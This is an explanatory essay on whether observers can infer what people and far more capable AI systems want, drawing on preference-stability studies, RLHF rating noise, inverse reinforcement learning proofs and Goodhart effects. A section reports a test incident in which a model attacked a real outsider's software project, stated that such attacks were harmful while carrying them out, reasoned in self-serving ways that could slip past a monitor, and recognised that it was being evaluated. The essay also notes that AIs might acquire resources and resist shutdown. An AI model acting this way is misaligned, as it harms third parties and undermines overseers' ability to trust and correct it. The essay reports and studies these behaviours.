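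The shared order is fairly well established. An earlier project found the gap between Switch and Loop in 17 of 19 countries, although it was statistically significant in only 11. The two countries without the gap had small samples. The percentages are less reliable, because people chose to visit the site and about a third of them were young, college-educated men. It is also unclear why the order is shared. Awad and colleagues attribute it to basic cognitive processes, but Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, point out that Awad and colleagues offer no evidence for this.

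Unlike most trolley studies, Jiang and Harvey also asked people to estimate what others would think. English and Chinese participants said how likely they were to act, and how many people out of 100 would find the act morally acceptable. Both groups thought others would accept it more readily than they would do it themselves. Earlier studies had asked participants how acceptable they personally found the act, and mostly got the opposite result. In one, 51 per cent were willing to act but only 43 per cent found it acceptable. These results suggest that people overestimate how readily others accept a sacrifice, much as Americans expected strangers to want a longer life than most of them wanted themselves. But this is weak evidence, because the studies used different samples and scales.

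### What the menu leaves out

The Moral Machine offered visitors only two options. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, repeated its questions with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, and gave about half of them the third option of treating both groups equally. Of those forced to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved the women, but 97.9 per cent of those who could choose equal treatment chose it.

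The two answers don't contradict each other, because someone might want the car to ignore sex but still choose to save the woman if the car couldn't ignore it. But an AI that had learned only from the forced choices would have concluded that nearly nine people in ten want cars to favour women, when almost nobody does. No amount of agreement between observers who had seen the same two options would correct this mistake.

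The wording of the third option mattered too. When Bigman and Gray rephrased it to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features, most people still chose it when the pedestrians differed in sex, fitness or social status. But when some pedestrians were breaking the law, 53.1 per cent now preferred to spare the law-abiding ones. The second sample came from an online panel, which may explain some of the change. Paulo and co-authors, who include Bigman, add that people can understand "equal" treatment in different ways, such as tossing a coin or having the car stay in its lane. Respondents who all chose equal treatment might therefore want the car to act differently.

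### Asking the same person again

The Moral Machine chose from about 26 million dilemmas, so visitors almost never saw the same one twice, and nobody can tell whether they would have repeated their answers. Studies of kidney allocation can test this by asking the same question again. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They repeated six of the choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks, shuffling the layout to make participants less likely to recognise them. In the larger of two experiments, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse.

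The results set a lower and an upper limit on how well an observer could predict these people's choices. An observer who knew nothing about a participant could reach the lower limit by always naming the more popular patient. Even a perfectly informed observer, who named the patient that the participant usually chose, would be wrong whenever the participant chose differently.

| Choice (the patients also differed in other ways) | Right by naming the popular patient | Right by knowing the person's usual answer |
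|---|---|---|
| Three choices designed to be easy | 99% or more | 99% or more |
| 25 more years of life, or 20 for someone who has waited longer | 63% | 86% |
| 10 more years for someone with a dependant, or 20 for someone without | 53% | 86% |
| 5 more years after a long wait, or 10 after a shorter one | 72% | 88% |

Nobody can reliably predict a person's answer if it changes when the question is repeated. The highest accuracy a prediction could reach is probably a little lower than the table suggests, because Boerstler and colleagues worked out each person's usual answer from the same responses they were scoring. Someone who answered a question 20 times by tossing a coin would appear to give their "usual" answer about 59 per cent of the time.

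Observers also rarely get to ask 20 times. If everyone gave their usual answer 86 per cent of the time, an observer who had heard one earlier answer would predict the next one correctly only 76 per cent of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). For a trade-off that nobody has faced, an observer may not have even one earlier answer.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each session to predict that person's choice between every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person on different days agreed 80 per cent of the time on average, compared with 73 per cent for models of two different people. A simulated participant who followed one fixed rule scored 89 per cent, so some of the apparent inconsistency comes from having only 60 answers per session. The models of different people were also fitted to more data. Even so, the gap between 80 and 73 per cent is surprisingly small.

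A larger study supports these results. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed 404 people through three to five sessions and found that they departed from their usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the choice. They were less consistent when more of the patients' features favoured opposite choices. AI models, each trained on one person's answers, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent group than for the most consistent. Boerstler and colleagues cite similar figures for trolley problems, from a study in which 8 to 20 per cent of people changed their verdict when asked again.

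As in the example of the two judges, people had trouble where the considerations conflicted. Carelessness is not the main explanation for their inconsistency, because participants took longer over answers that differed from their usual ones, and nearly everyone was consistent about the easy choices. In one easy choice, the patients differed in as many ways as in the hard ones, but almost all participants favoured the same patient.

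These people may have been close to indifferent, which is the most reassuring interpretation. If a woman thinks two patients deserve the kidney about equally, she may pick either, and it matters very little to her if an AI picks the "wrong" one. This interpretation has some support, because people were less consistent when the model of their choices gave the two patients similar scores. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes another possibility, in which someone neither prefers one option nor finds the two equal, because they are good in such different ways. Its example is a choice between a democratic country where you risk poverty and a secure one without political freedom. Slightly improving one option would help to tell the two cases apart. An extra month of life for either patient should settle the matter if the woman is indifferent, but it will make no difference if she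 can't compare them.

When people's answers change, it is also unclear which to believe. Some participants in the study by Keswani and colleagues gradually relied more on the one feature they cared about most. They may have been working out what they thought, in which case an AI should use their later answers, or they may just as well have been getting tired, in which case it should use the earlier ones. We can't tell which from their choices alone. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports a related set of interviews in which four people changed their minds about whether a feature mattered at all while explaining their reasons.

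### Training AI on constructed answers

Developers already train AI systems on answers like these. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare an AI's responses, and developers train the AI to produce responses that score well. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) suggests treating such ratings as survey answers rather than observations of stable preferences.

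Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two public datasets for people who had rated nearly the same thing more than once. In one, participants rated how harmful requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, 71 per cent of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17 per cent were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. In the other dataset, someone rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

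Ghafouri and colleagues think these two people had different problems. There is little to like or dislike in a greeting, so the second person probably had no preference and gave a number because the task required one. A constructed preference, which depends on which consideration came to mind, carries at least some information about what the person cares about. The researchers sorted 44 large changes in ratings of identical material, putting 25 in the first group and 14 in the second. The numbers are small and the sorting was their own judgement, but the distinction is useful because an AI should ignore a rating that means nothing but might learn something from a constructed preference.

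Averaging over many people may not remove the problem. The less consistent half of the participants rated requests as 13 points less harmful on average, and leaving out the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict for 18.6 per cent of requests. (Part of this may be arithmetic, since someone who rates almost everything at 100 has little room to be inconsistent.)

In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two AI responses and then explained their choice. Four times each, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had picked. They failed to object 91 per cent of the time, and many praised the response they had turned down. This suggests that few of them held a preference strong enough to defend. But they could no longer see both responses and may have trusted the page over their own memory, so the result doesn't prove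 that they had no preference.

Several groups have responded by proposing that AI should learn people's reasons as well as their choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* divides a decision into three steps: a person judges the options by each value separately, weighs those judgements against each other where possible, and then acts. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that a model of why people hold their values could guide decisions in new situations, though they describe most such work as still theoretical. Knowing people's reasons should help with the first step. An observer who knows that a man values honesty because it lets people trust him can say more about a new case than one who has only a list of his past choices. But a new trade-off makes the second step difficult, because a man's reasons for valuing both long life and his memories don't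 establish how much of one he would give up for the other.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, go further and do without fixed preferences. On their theory, people act by answering a question such as what a person like them does in a situation like this one, and their tastes form along the way from experience and culture. If so, an observer from the same culture might predict even an answer that someone has only just formed, as long as both of them compared the new situation to the same familiar one. A man might accept the memory treatment if he thought of it as medicine but refuse it if he thought of it as abandoning his children.

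Whoever asks the question can influence which resemblance the person answering sees, and the influence may last. Wu cites experiments in which people were misled about which face they had chosen, and then made later choices that matched the false report. In other experiments he cites, people who were misled about their answers to political questions changed how they intended to vote. An AI that asked people about the memory treatment could therefore help create the preference it was trying to learn.

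## Can people tell what an agent far more capable than themselves wants?

Observers of a much more capable agent often don't understand what its actions will achieve, and without that understanding they can't infer what it wants. Suppose a chess player gives up her queen and gets nothing for it that a beginner can see. She may be trying to win, or she may be trying to lose, perhaps because someone has bribed her. The beginner can't tell which, because he doesn't play well enough to judge how much the move helps her win. By contrast, the people who watched a student look for lunch, or shapes chase each other, understood what each action would achieve.

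Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, gives an idea of how large the error can be. Suppose the beginner starts out 95 per cent sure that she wants to win. He thinks a player who wanted to win would make this sacrifice 1 per cent of the time, and one who wanted to lose would make it 50 per cent of the time. The probability that she wants to lose is then

(0.05 × 0.50) / (0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.025 / 0.0345 ≈ 0.72.

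A grandmaster starts from the same 95 per cent but sees that the sacrifice forces checkmate. A player who wanted to win would almost certainly play it, and one who wanted to lose almost never would.

| Observer | Chance of the move if she wants to win | Chance if she wants to lose | Conclusion: she wants to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 1% | 50% | 72% |
| Grandmaster | 90% | 1% | 0.06% |
| Beginner who knows his limits | 10% | 10% | 5% |

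In Mindermann and Armstrong's terms, the beginner misjudges the stronger player's planner and therefore her reward function. Consulting other beginners can do harm because they make the same mistake. Each beginner thinks the move is 50 times more likely to come from someone who wants to lose, so an AI that treated two of their judgments as independent evidence would be more than 99 per cent sure that she wanted to lose.

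The beginner in the last row realises that he doesn't know what a strong player would do in this position, whatever her goal. He avoids the mistake, but he also learns nothing from the move and keeps the opinion he started with, even if it was wrong.

The first beginner can do better by waiting for the end of the game. Suppose he thinks the strong player would win 90 per cent of the time if she wanted to and 1 per cent of the time if she wanted to lose. When she wins, his estimate of the chance that she wanted to lose falls from 72 per cent to about 3 per cent. This works because even a beginner can recognise checkmate. It wouldn't work for Christiano and colleagues' guarded diamond, where good and bad outcomes can look the same on camera. A strong player who wanted to lose could also fool the beginner with a mistake too subtle for him to notice, and he would conclude that she had tried her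 best.

### Predicting minds by imitating them

Yudkowsky thinks the problem is more fundamental than a lack of skill. In *Humans in Funny Suits*, he argues that a human brain is far too complicated for anyone to understand from scratch, so people predict each other by making their own brains imitate the other person's. He calls this empathic inference. It is a version of simulation theory, and he thinks it evolved because the only minds our ancestors had to predict in detail worked more or less like their own. It depends on the two minds being similar, so it fails for an emotion that no human brain can produce.

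His best example of a capable process with no human feelings is natural selection, which builds complex machines without wanting anything. Even with professional training and a great deal of data, biologists found it hard to stop thinking of it in human terms. In the 1960s, for instance, V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that animals limit their own breeding so that the group doesn't run out of food. A sensible planner might arrange this, but most biologists came to reject it as a general account, since animals that breed more leave more descendants.

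Yudkowsky also thinks an AI may not have the same difficulty telling what people want. In *Sympathetic Minds*, he argues that it could predict people without imitating them, by modeling a person as it would any other object. He imagines an AI that cares only about paperclips but still needs human help. It might display a smile because smiling makes people cooperative. Observers who tried to explain the smile by asking what would make them smile would all be wrong.

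His claim that people can understand minds only by imitation is probably too strong. Saxe's evidence suggests that people also rely on shared theories, and they can learn from experience. A reader of Armstrong's *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* pointed out that traders have long dealt with distant civilisations, and that people get fairly good at reading animals once they know the signs. The reader thought we could learn to read other minds too, provided they were consistent over time and couldn't lie perfectly. But a developer can change an AI overnight with an update, and the AI may become good at misleading people, so we can't safely assume that either condition holds.

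Armstrong expects that humans and aliens would misread each other's motives however much information they had. He doesn't think relying less on our usual faculty for reading motives would fix this, because we would make fewer errors about the wind and the stock market but more about people. Byrnes is more hopeful and thinks even an alien could learn from clear examples, but somebody has to label those examples. Although humans can do that for human wants, nobody would know which labels were correct for an agent far more capable than us.

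### Reading goals from efficient action

Another reply is that similarity doesn't matter. Dennett's intentional stance is the strategy of treating something as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicting that it will do whatever serves those wants. His favourite example was a chess computer. An opponent could in principle predict its moves from its program or its circuits, but does better to assume that it will play good moves. In *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), Dennett counts any system that people can predict this way as an intentional system, "whatever its innards".

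People seem to take this stance by the age of one. György Gergely and colleagues (1995) showed one-year-olds a circle that jumped over a barrier to reach another circle. When the researchers removed the barrier, the infants looked longer if the circle still jumped than if it went straight. This suggests that they expected the circle to reach its goal efficiently, even though it has no brain for them to imitate.

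The stance can work even when the agent is far more capable than the observer. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky writes that he couldn't predict a single move by former world chess champion Garry Kasparov, but could confidently predict that Kasparov would beat an ordinary grandmaster. Similarly, a passenger in a strange city can't predict any of the turns a friend will take to the airport, but knows they will end up there.

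In both examples, though, Yudkowsky already knows the goal and predicts the result. To attribute a desire, people have to infer the goal from the results. A passenger who didn't know where the friend was going could work it out by watching many drives that started from different houses, went around different roadworks, and all ended at the airport. This requires repeated trips and a destination the passenger can recognise. People have neither when an agent does something enormous once, for a result they can't evaluate.

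Even a long record of an agent's behavior may not reveal its goals, because agents with different goals often need the same things first. An AI that wanted to cure diseases and one that wanted to make paperclips would both have reason to acquire money and computers, and to keep people from switching them off. An observer could see that each was acting efficiently and still not know which was which until the AIs had what they needed. People with different values agree about health and wealth for the same reason.

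Dennett held that beliefs and desires are real patterns in behaviour, but that only someone who adopts the intentional stance can see them. If two quite different sets of wants predicted an agent's behaviour equally well, he accepted that there might be no further fact about which was correct. That wouldn't reassure someone deciding whether to trust the agent, because the two sets might predict different behaviour in a new situation.

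### Shapes, dogs, rivers and God

People attribute wants to many things besides each other, and these cases suggest what happens when the usual checks are missing. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box with a door. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people, and a common story had the large triangle bullying the other two. The students agreed closely even though the shapes were not agents.

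Dogs do have wants and feelings, so observers can be right about them. Many owners believe that a dog looks guilty when it has misbehaved. Alexandra Horowitz (2009) tested this with 14 dogs by sometimes misinforming the owners about whether the dog had eaten a forbidden treat. The dogs' "guilty" look depended on whether the owner scolded them, not on whether they had eaten the treat. In *Barking Up the Wrong Tree* (2025), Holly Molinaro and Clive Wynne edited videos so that a dog reacting to one thing seemed to be reacting to another. Viewers thought the dog was happy if it seemed to be looking at its lead and upset if it seemed to be looking at a vacuum cleaner, although its behaviour was identical. They inferred the dog's feelings from the situation. This method often works for judging other people, since most of us would feel much the same in the same situation.

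People also disagree about which things can want anything. In *Grounding principles for inferring agency*, ojalehto, Medin and García (2017) gave pictures of 16 things, from a young woman to a rock, to students in the United States and adults from the Ngöbe, an indigenous people of Panama. Participants ranked the things on capacities including thought, communication and desire, and could leave out anything they thought lacked the capacity. Averaged over the capacities, the Ngöbe included plants 55 per cent of the time and the students 21 per cent. For things such as the sun, the ocean and rocks, the figures were 45 and 8 per cent. The two groups included robots and computers about equally often, but the students ranked them higher.

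Each group had only 11 people, but ojalehto and colleagues found two distinct shared models of agency in a second experiment with larger samples. They think the students mostly treat agency as something that goes on in a conscious mind, while the Ngöbe treat it as a capacity to interact with other things. On this account, the Ngöbe aren't mistakenly applying human psychology to plants. If they're right, the two groups could notice the same behaviour, as the Germans and the Shuar did with the moving arrowheads, and still draw different conclusions about what caused it.

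For believers, God is the clearest case of an agent far more capable than themselves. Nicholas Epley and colleagues (2009) asked Americans for their own views on issues such as abortion, and for the views of God, the average American and various public figures. People's own views matched the views they attributed to God more closely than those they attributed to anyone else. When the researchers changed participants' own opinions, for example with persuasive arguments about affirmative action, participants' estimates of God's opinion moved too, while their estimates of other people's opinions moved less consistently. This suggests that the match does not arise only because believers take their opinions from God.

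Whether or not God exists, the study suggests that when people judge a very capable agent, and no event can clearly prove them wrong, they rely even more on their own views than when they judge a neighbour. Their agreement then depends on how alike they are, and would be a poor guide to what the agent wants.

### Do people think AI systems want things?

AI systems already outdo human experts in parts of mathematics. People can check a proof that they could never have found, so in mathematics they can at least tell whether the system has done what they asked. Most of what people might want from a very capable AI is harder to check.

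People disagree about whether AI systems want things partly because they use the word "want" in different senses. Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner (2007) had about two thousand people compare characters that included a baby, a dog, a robot and God. The answers varied along two dimensions, which the researchers called experience (hunger, pain and desire) and agency (planning, memory and self-control). Respondents rated the robot as having some agency and almost no experience, and God as having a great deal of agency and very little experience. So someone who says an AI wants nothing may mean only that it feels no desire, and may still expect it to pursue a goal, which matters more for safety than whether it feels desire.

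Researchers have also measured how readily people explain a machine's behaviour by its wants. Serena Marchesi and colleagues (2019) showed people pictures of a humanoid robot and asked them to place a slider between two explanations of its behaviour. For one scene, the explanations were that the robot was trying to see its opponent's cards and that it had briefly lost its balance. On a scale from 0 for purely mechanical to 100 for purely mental, the average was about 41, and individuals differed a good deal. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) found that about two thirds of 300 Americans thought ChatGPT might have at least some capacity for experience, and that people who used it more were more inclined to think so. People in both studies agreed far less than Heider and Simmel's students, who were nearly unanimous, although the second study asked about consciousness rather than wants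 and both predate current systems.

Specialists disagree too. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, criticises research on whether AI models scheme, or secretly pursue goals their developers don't share. It compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. When the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird", some people thought she had invented a name for it, but she might have been signing about the water and then the bird. The paper argues that research on scheming similarly relies too much on striking anecdotes, too readily attributes human traits to models, and lacks a clear theory of what would count as scheming.

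*Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT* goes further and argues that the system has no interests or values, and so no point of view for anyone to adopt. If that is right, empathic inference about it can't succeed. But its behaviour could still have a direction that an observer could learn to predict, which is all Dennett's stance requires.

People can also err by attributing too few mental states to an agent. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are* recalls that twentieth-century scientists long refused to explain animal behaviour by mental states, partly for fear of anthropomorphism, and later found complex cognition in apes, crows and octopuses. In *When Anthropomorphism Became Stupid*, Yudkowsky argues that it became unreasonable to think a river was angry once people knew how much processing anger takes and could see that a river does none of it. Looking inside an AI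 model doesn't settle whether it has mental states so easily, because the model does an enormous amount of processing.

### A model whose answers and conduct differed

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Anthropic's model Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise when the model attacked a software project maintained by a real person who had no part in it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. The attack was the most serious of several such actions, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off.

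The attack alone doesn't show what the model wanted, because an act depends on beliefs as well as wants. A man who fires a real gun believing it's a stage prop isn't trying to kill anyone. The model's reasoning often described the maintainer as a simulated part of the test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI's researchers didn't yet know "when the agent understood it was taking real world action".

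AISI then tried to separate the two explanations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took the summary of earlier work that the model was relying on just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real and unrelated to the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. After about four additions, it mostly answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. In the simulation, it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section forbidding the attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

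Observers who saw only the model's answers would think it wanted to avoid harming people, while those who saw only what it did would think it didn't care. The observers in each group would agree with one another, however many there were.

The answers and the attacks came from separate continuations of the same record, so the gap between them isn't quite hypocrisy. But the reasoning that led to attacks also mentioned harm to real people in 11 to 57 per cent of cases, depending on the model. When the researchers asked whether an attack would cause harm, six of the seven models in this comparison often gave answers that their conduct contradicted. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

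Järviniemi and colleagues offer two explanations. One is motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it carry on with its task. The evidence for this is that Mythos 5 gave more bad arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, and all of the clearly invalid ones supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. Anthropic found a similar bias when it analysed separate incidents of its own. The other explanation is that the model learned in training to answer direct questions well, but this training carried over less well to long, difficult tasks. Both could be true, but they have different implications for what the model wants. If the first is the whole story, the model has a fairly stable drive to finish tasks and reasons in ways that let it do so. Under the second, there may be no single want behind both its answers and its actions. The researchers didn't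 have enough information about the model's training to decide between the explanations, and they tested only cybersecurity tasks.

Good behaviour was just as hard to interpret. In a larger set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to complete an attack on an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's later Opus 5.5 never did. Yet GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 may have wanted different things. Opus 5.5's reasoning mostly cited harm or the limits of the task as reasons to stop, while GPT-5.5's mostly cited practical obstacles, so GPT-5.5 might have gone ahead if the attack had been easier.

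Written reasoning like this is useful evidence, and AISI's investigation depended on it, but it comes from the model under investigation and nobody can reliably check it. It can also mislead readers. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, the company's automated monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

These investigators had three advantages that nobody has with a human suspect: they could read the model's full reasoning, replay the same moment with different information, and understand every step of the attack. They would lose the third advantage with an agent far more capable than themselves.

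Some models already make such experiments harder to interpret by recognising them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted an attack in 32 per cent of the simulated runs, but in 89 per cent it correctly stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its conduct is weak evidence of what it would do to a real person. Newer Anthropic models attacked much less than Mythos 5 but also suspected more often that their alignment was being tested. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company linked the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for the later Mythos 5.2, but hardly estimated how this changed the model's behaviour. If a model could recognise every test, it would pass whether it wanted to respect people's limits or only to look as if it did. The two columns of the chess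 table would then hold the same number, and an observer could not tell which the model wanted, however many tests it passed.

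## What does a worst-case guarantee need, and what does a wrong assumption cost?

Suppose an AI had a complete list of what a woman would do in every possible situation. It could look up how she would answer an offer of two hundred extra years of life, but it still might not know what she wants. Christiano calls the remaining task the "easy goal inference problem", which is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given the whole list and unlimited computing power. It is easy only compared with the task of a real value learner, which would have far less information, and he thinks the general problem is wide open.

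An AI that only copies people doesn't have to work out why they act as they do. If a doctor normally refuses to prescribe antibiotics for colds but gives in on Friday afternoons, a perfect copy of her would do the same. To do better than she does, an AI has to decide whether she gives in because she is tired or because she feels sorry for patients facing a weekend of illness. If she is just tired, the AI should refuse on Fridays as well, but if she feels sorry for them, perhaps it should sometimes give in on other days too.

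AI researchers usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but Christiano points out that predicting a person perfectly leads only to "human mimicry and no farther". To do better than the person, an AI needs an account of the person's mistakes, and Mindermann and Armstrong proved that behaviour alone can't provide one. A simple account may be good enough for driving, where people act fairly rationally, but Christiano doubts it would be enough for designing a city or running a company.

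An AI that is wrong about what someone wants can even predict their actions better than one that is right. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. An AI that thinks he enjoys boring work will predict his actions correctly 99 per cent of the time. One that knows about the goal could do better, but if it slightly misunderstands how he pursues it, its accuracy might fall below 99 per cent.

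They also simulated Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it to the last day. After six days, a program that modelled her as rational apart from random errors assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. Given the same behaviour, a program that allowed for procrastination never assigned this a high probability.

### A bound for every option

Let u(a) be the true value of option a to a person, and û(a) the AI's estimate of it. The AI picks the option with the highest estimate. Its regret is the value lost by acting on estimates instead of true values: the value of the best option minus the value of the one it picked. If no estimate is wrong by more than ε, then

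u(picked) ≥ û(picked) − ε ≥ û(best) − ε ≥ u(best) − 2ε,

so regret is at most 2ε. This simple guarantee requires a limit on the error for every option the AI could choose.

A limit on the average error is much weaker than a limit on the worst-case error. If the average error over 10,000 options is 0.01, then 9,999 estimates could be perfect and the last one wrong by 100. If that estimate is too high, the AI will probably pick that option.

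Armstrong's assumption makes one person's judgment of another informative, but it doesn't set such a limit. The guarantee also requires that u(a) exist, and u(a) doesn't exist if a man has no settled preference about losing his memories.

### Ten thousand options

An optimiser, a system that searches for the option with the highest estimate, can turn a few unreliable estimates into a large loss. Suppose an AI chooses among 10,000 options whose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It estimates the values of the 9,900 familiar options almost perfectly, but its estimates for the 100 unfamiliar ones contain independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation 5.

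| | Familiar options | Unfamiliar options |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 9,900 | 100 |
| Standard deviation of errors | almost 0 | 5 |
| Highest estimate, typically | 3.8 | 12.8 |
| True value of that option, on average | 3.8 | 0.5 |

The estimates for unfamiliar options have a standard deviation of √(1² + 5²), or about 5.1. The highest of 100 such estimates is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, or 12.8, so the AI nearly always picks an unfamiliar option. But true values account for only 1 of the 26 units of variance in those estimates, so the true value of the option it picks is, on average, one twenty-sixth of the estimate. The AI therefore gets about 0.5 when it could have had 3.8.

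An average-case test would miss the problem, because across all 10,000 options the errors average only 0.04 in size and the estimates correlate with the true values at 0.89. More data about the familiar options wouldn't help, because the AI already gets those right.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable when people use it as a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant call it extremal Goodhart when the search for a high score leads to cases unlike those in which the score was a good guide. The example also includes what they call regressional Goodhart, because any search for the highest estimate favours estimates that happen to be too high. An AI could divide its estimates for unfamiliar options by 26, and would then choose a familiar one, but only if it had an accurate measure of how large its errors are on subjects where nobody has ever corrected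 it.

The result of 0.5 is disappointing but still better than an average option. It would be worse if unfamiliar options were mostly bad, as random radical changes to a life presumably are. If they were worth 10 points less on average, the AI would usually choose a familiar option, but it would have about a 28 per cent chance of picking an unfamiliar one, whose true value would be around −9.4.

### What behaviour leaves open

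Mathematicians have studied how errors like these can arise even with unlimited data. For example, a woman can take a ferry to work or drive. Half of the crossings are calm and half are rough, and she can't predict which she will get. An AI works out from her choices that a crossing is worth 2 to her on average. She might value every crossing at 2, or she might value a calm one at 10 and a rough one at −6. Both accounts fit her choices and lead to the same advice as long as calm and rough crossings remain equally likely.

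Then the ferry moves to a new route where nine crossings in ten are rough. If she values every crossing at 2, she should still take it. If she loves calm water and hates rough water, a crossing is now worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 6, or −4.4, on average, and she should drive. No amount of data from the old route would have shown which of these preferences she has.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved general results of this kind, assuming infinite data and a correct account of how the person acts on their wants. For most kinds of evidence they studied, the remaining ambiguity does no harm if the AI only needs to find the best course of action in the same environment. But if an action's chances of leading to each outcome change in a new environment, the evidence may not restrict the action's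 value there at all. In the ferry example, whatever value we choose for a crossing on the new route, some values for calm and rough water would produce it and still fit her past choices. This result assumes that the value of an action can vary with how it turns out.

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the difference between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank every course of action identically. They proved that two reward functions that fit the same data can differ by 1, the maximum, once the environment changes, however slightly. The same can happen if the AI plans with a different discount rate, which sets how much less later rewards count.

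This looks less alarming with numbers. If the share of calm crossings rose from 50 to 51 per cent, the woman could value a crossing at −100 only if she valued calm water at about −5,100 and rough water at about 5,100. It is sensible to assume that nobody feels so strongly about a ferry, but that assumption is normative, because her behaviour doesn't rule out such extreme values.

Watching her in more than one environment would help. If half of the winter crossings and four fifths of the summer ones are calm, we may be able to work out both numbers from her choices in the two seasons. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let a program choose the environments in which it watched an expert. They assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of known features and that the expert acted optimally apart from a known amount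 of randomness. They proved that, for all the environments it could choose from, the loss from acting on the learned reward function shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations.

For a new environment, the guarantee includes an extra error from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments could reveal. More demonstrations in those environments can't reduce this error. In one simulation, choosing among evenly varied environments cut the worst loss across 1,000 new ones to about a sixth of the loss after watching demonstrations in a single environment. When the available environments were less evenly varied, the worst loss fell only to about half.

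When choosing mazes in which to observe the expert, the program often picked ones with no reachable goal, because the expert's aimless wandering there revealed that it had no preference among the other squares. But nobody can yet put people in a situation that reveals how they weigh permanent bliss against an ordinary life. Observing another million hours of ordinary life would mostly improve estimates that are already good.

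### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

All of these results assume a correct model of how people act on their wants, and nobody has one. Skalse and Abate (2024) studied the effect of small errors in such a model in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They proved that a person can behave almost exactly as a standard model predicts and still have a reward function nearly as different as possible from the one the AI infers.

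If one man drinks tea on 51 mornings out of 100 and coffee on the rest, and another does the reverse, they behave almost identically but have opposite preferences. A slight error about how people choose could therefore make an AI mistake one man's preference for the other's. The mistake hardly matters for a single drink, but it would matter much more if the AI pursued that preference without limit, because a perfect optimiser makes the same choices whether a preference is strong or weak.

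Skalse and Abate also found that an arbitrarily small error about a person's discount rate, or about the effects of their actions, can lead to a reward function almost unrelated to the true one. But an error about how randomly the person chooses is harmless under the standard models of noisy choice. They suggest that researchers might avoid some of the bad results by ruling out certain reward functions in advance, as we did with the ferry. It is hard to be sure that this doesn't rule out the true one.

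The other 2024 paper by the same two researchers gives a more encouraging condition. A common model assumes that people choose better actions more often. Even if its details are wrong, it still leads to the best course of action in the same environment if the person takes the best action in each situation more often than any other. Alice doesn't meet this condition, because writing the paper is the best action on most days, and on most days she puts it off.

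In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) compared the damage done by biases with the damage done by ignoring them. A program that always assumed noisy rationality learned much less accurately than one given the correct model of the bias. The type of bias made far less difference to accuracy when the program had that model. In one example, a short-sighted agent headed for a nearby reward because it couldn't see a larger one further off. The program that assumed noisy rationality inferred that the distant reward couldn't be much larger.

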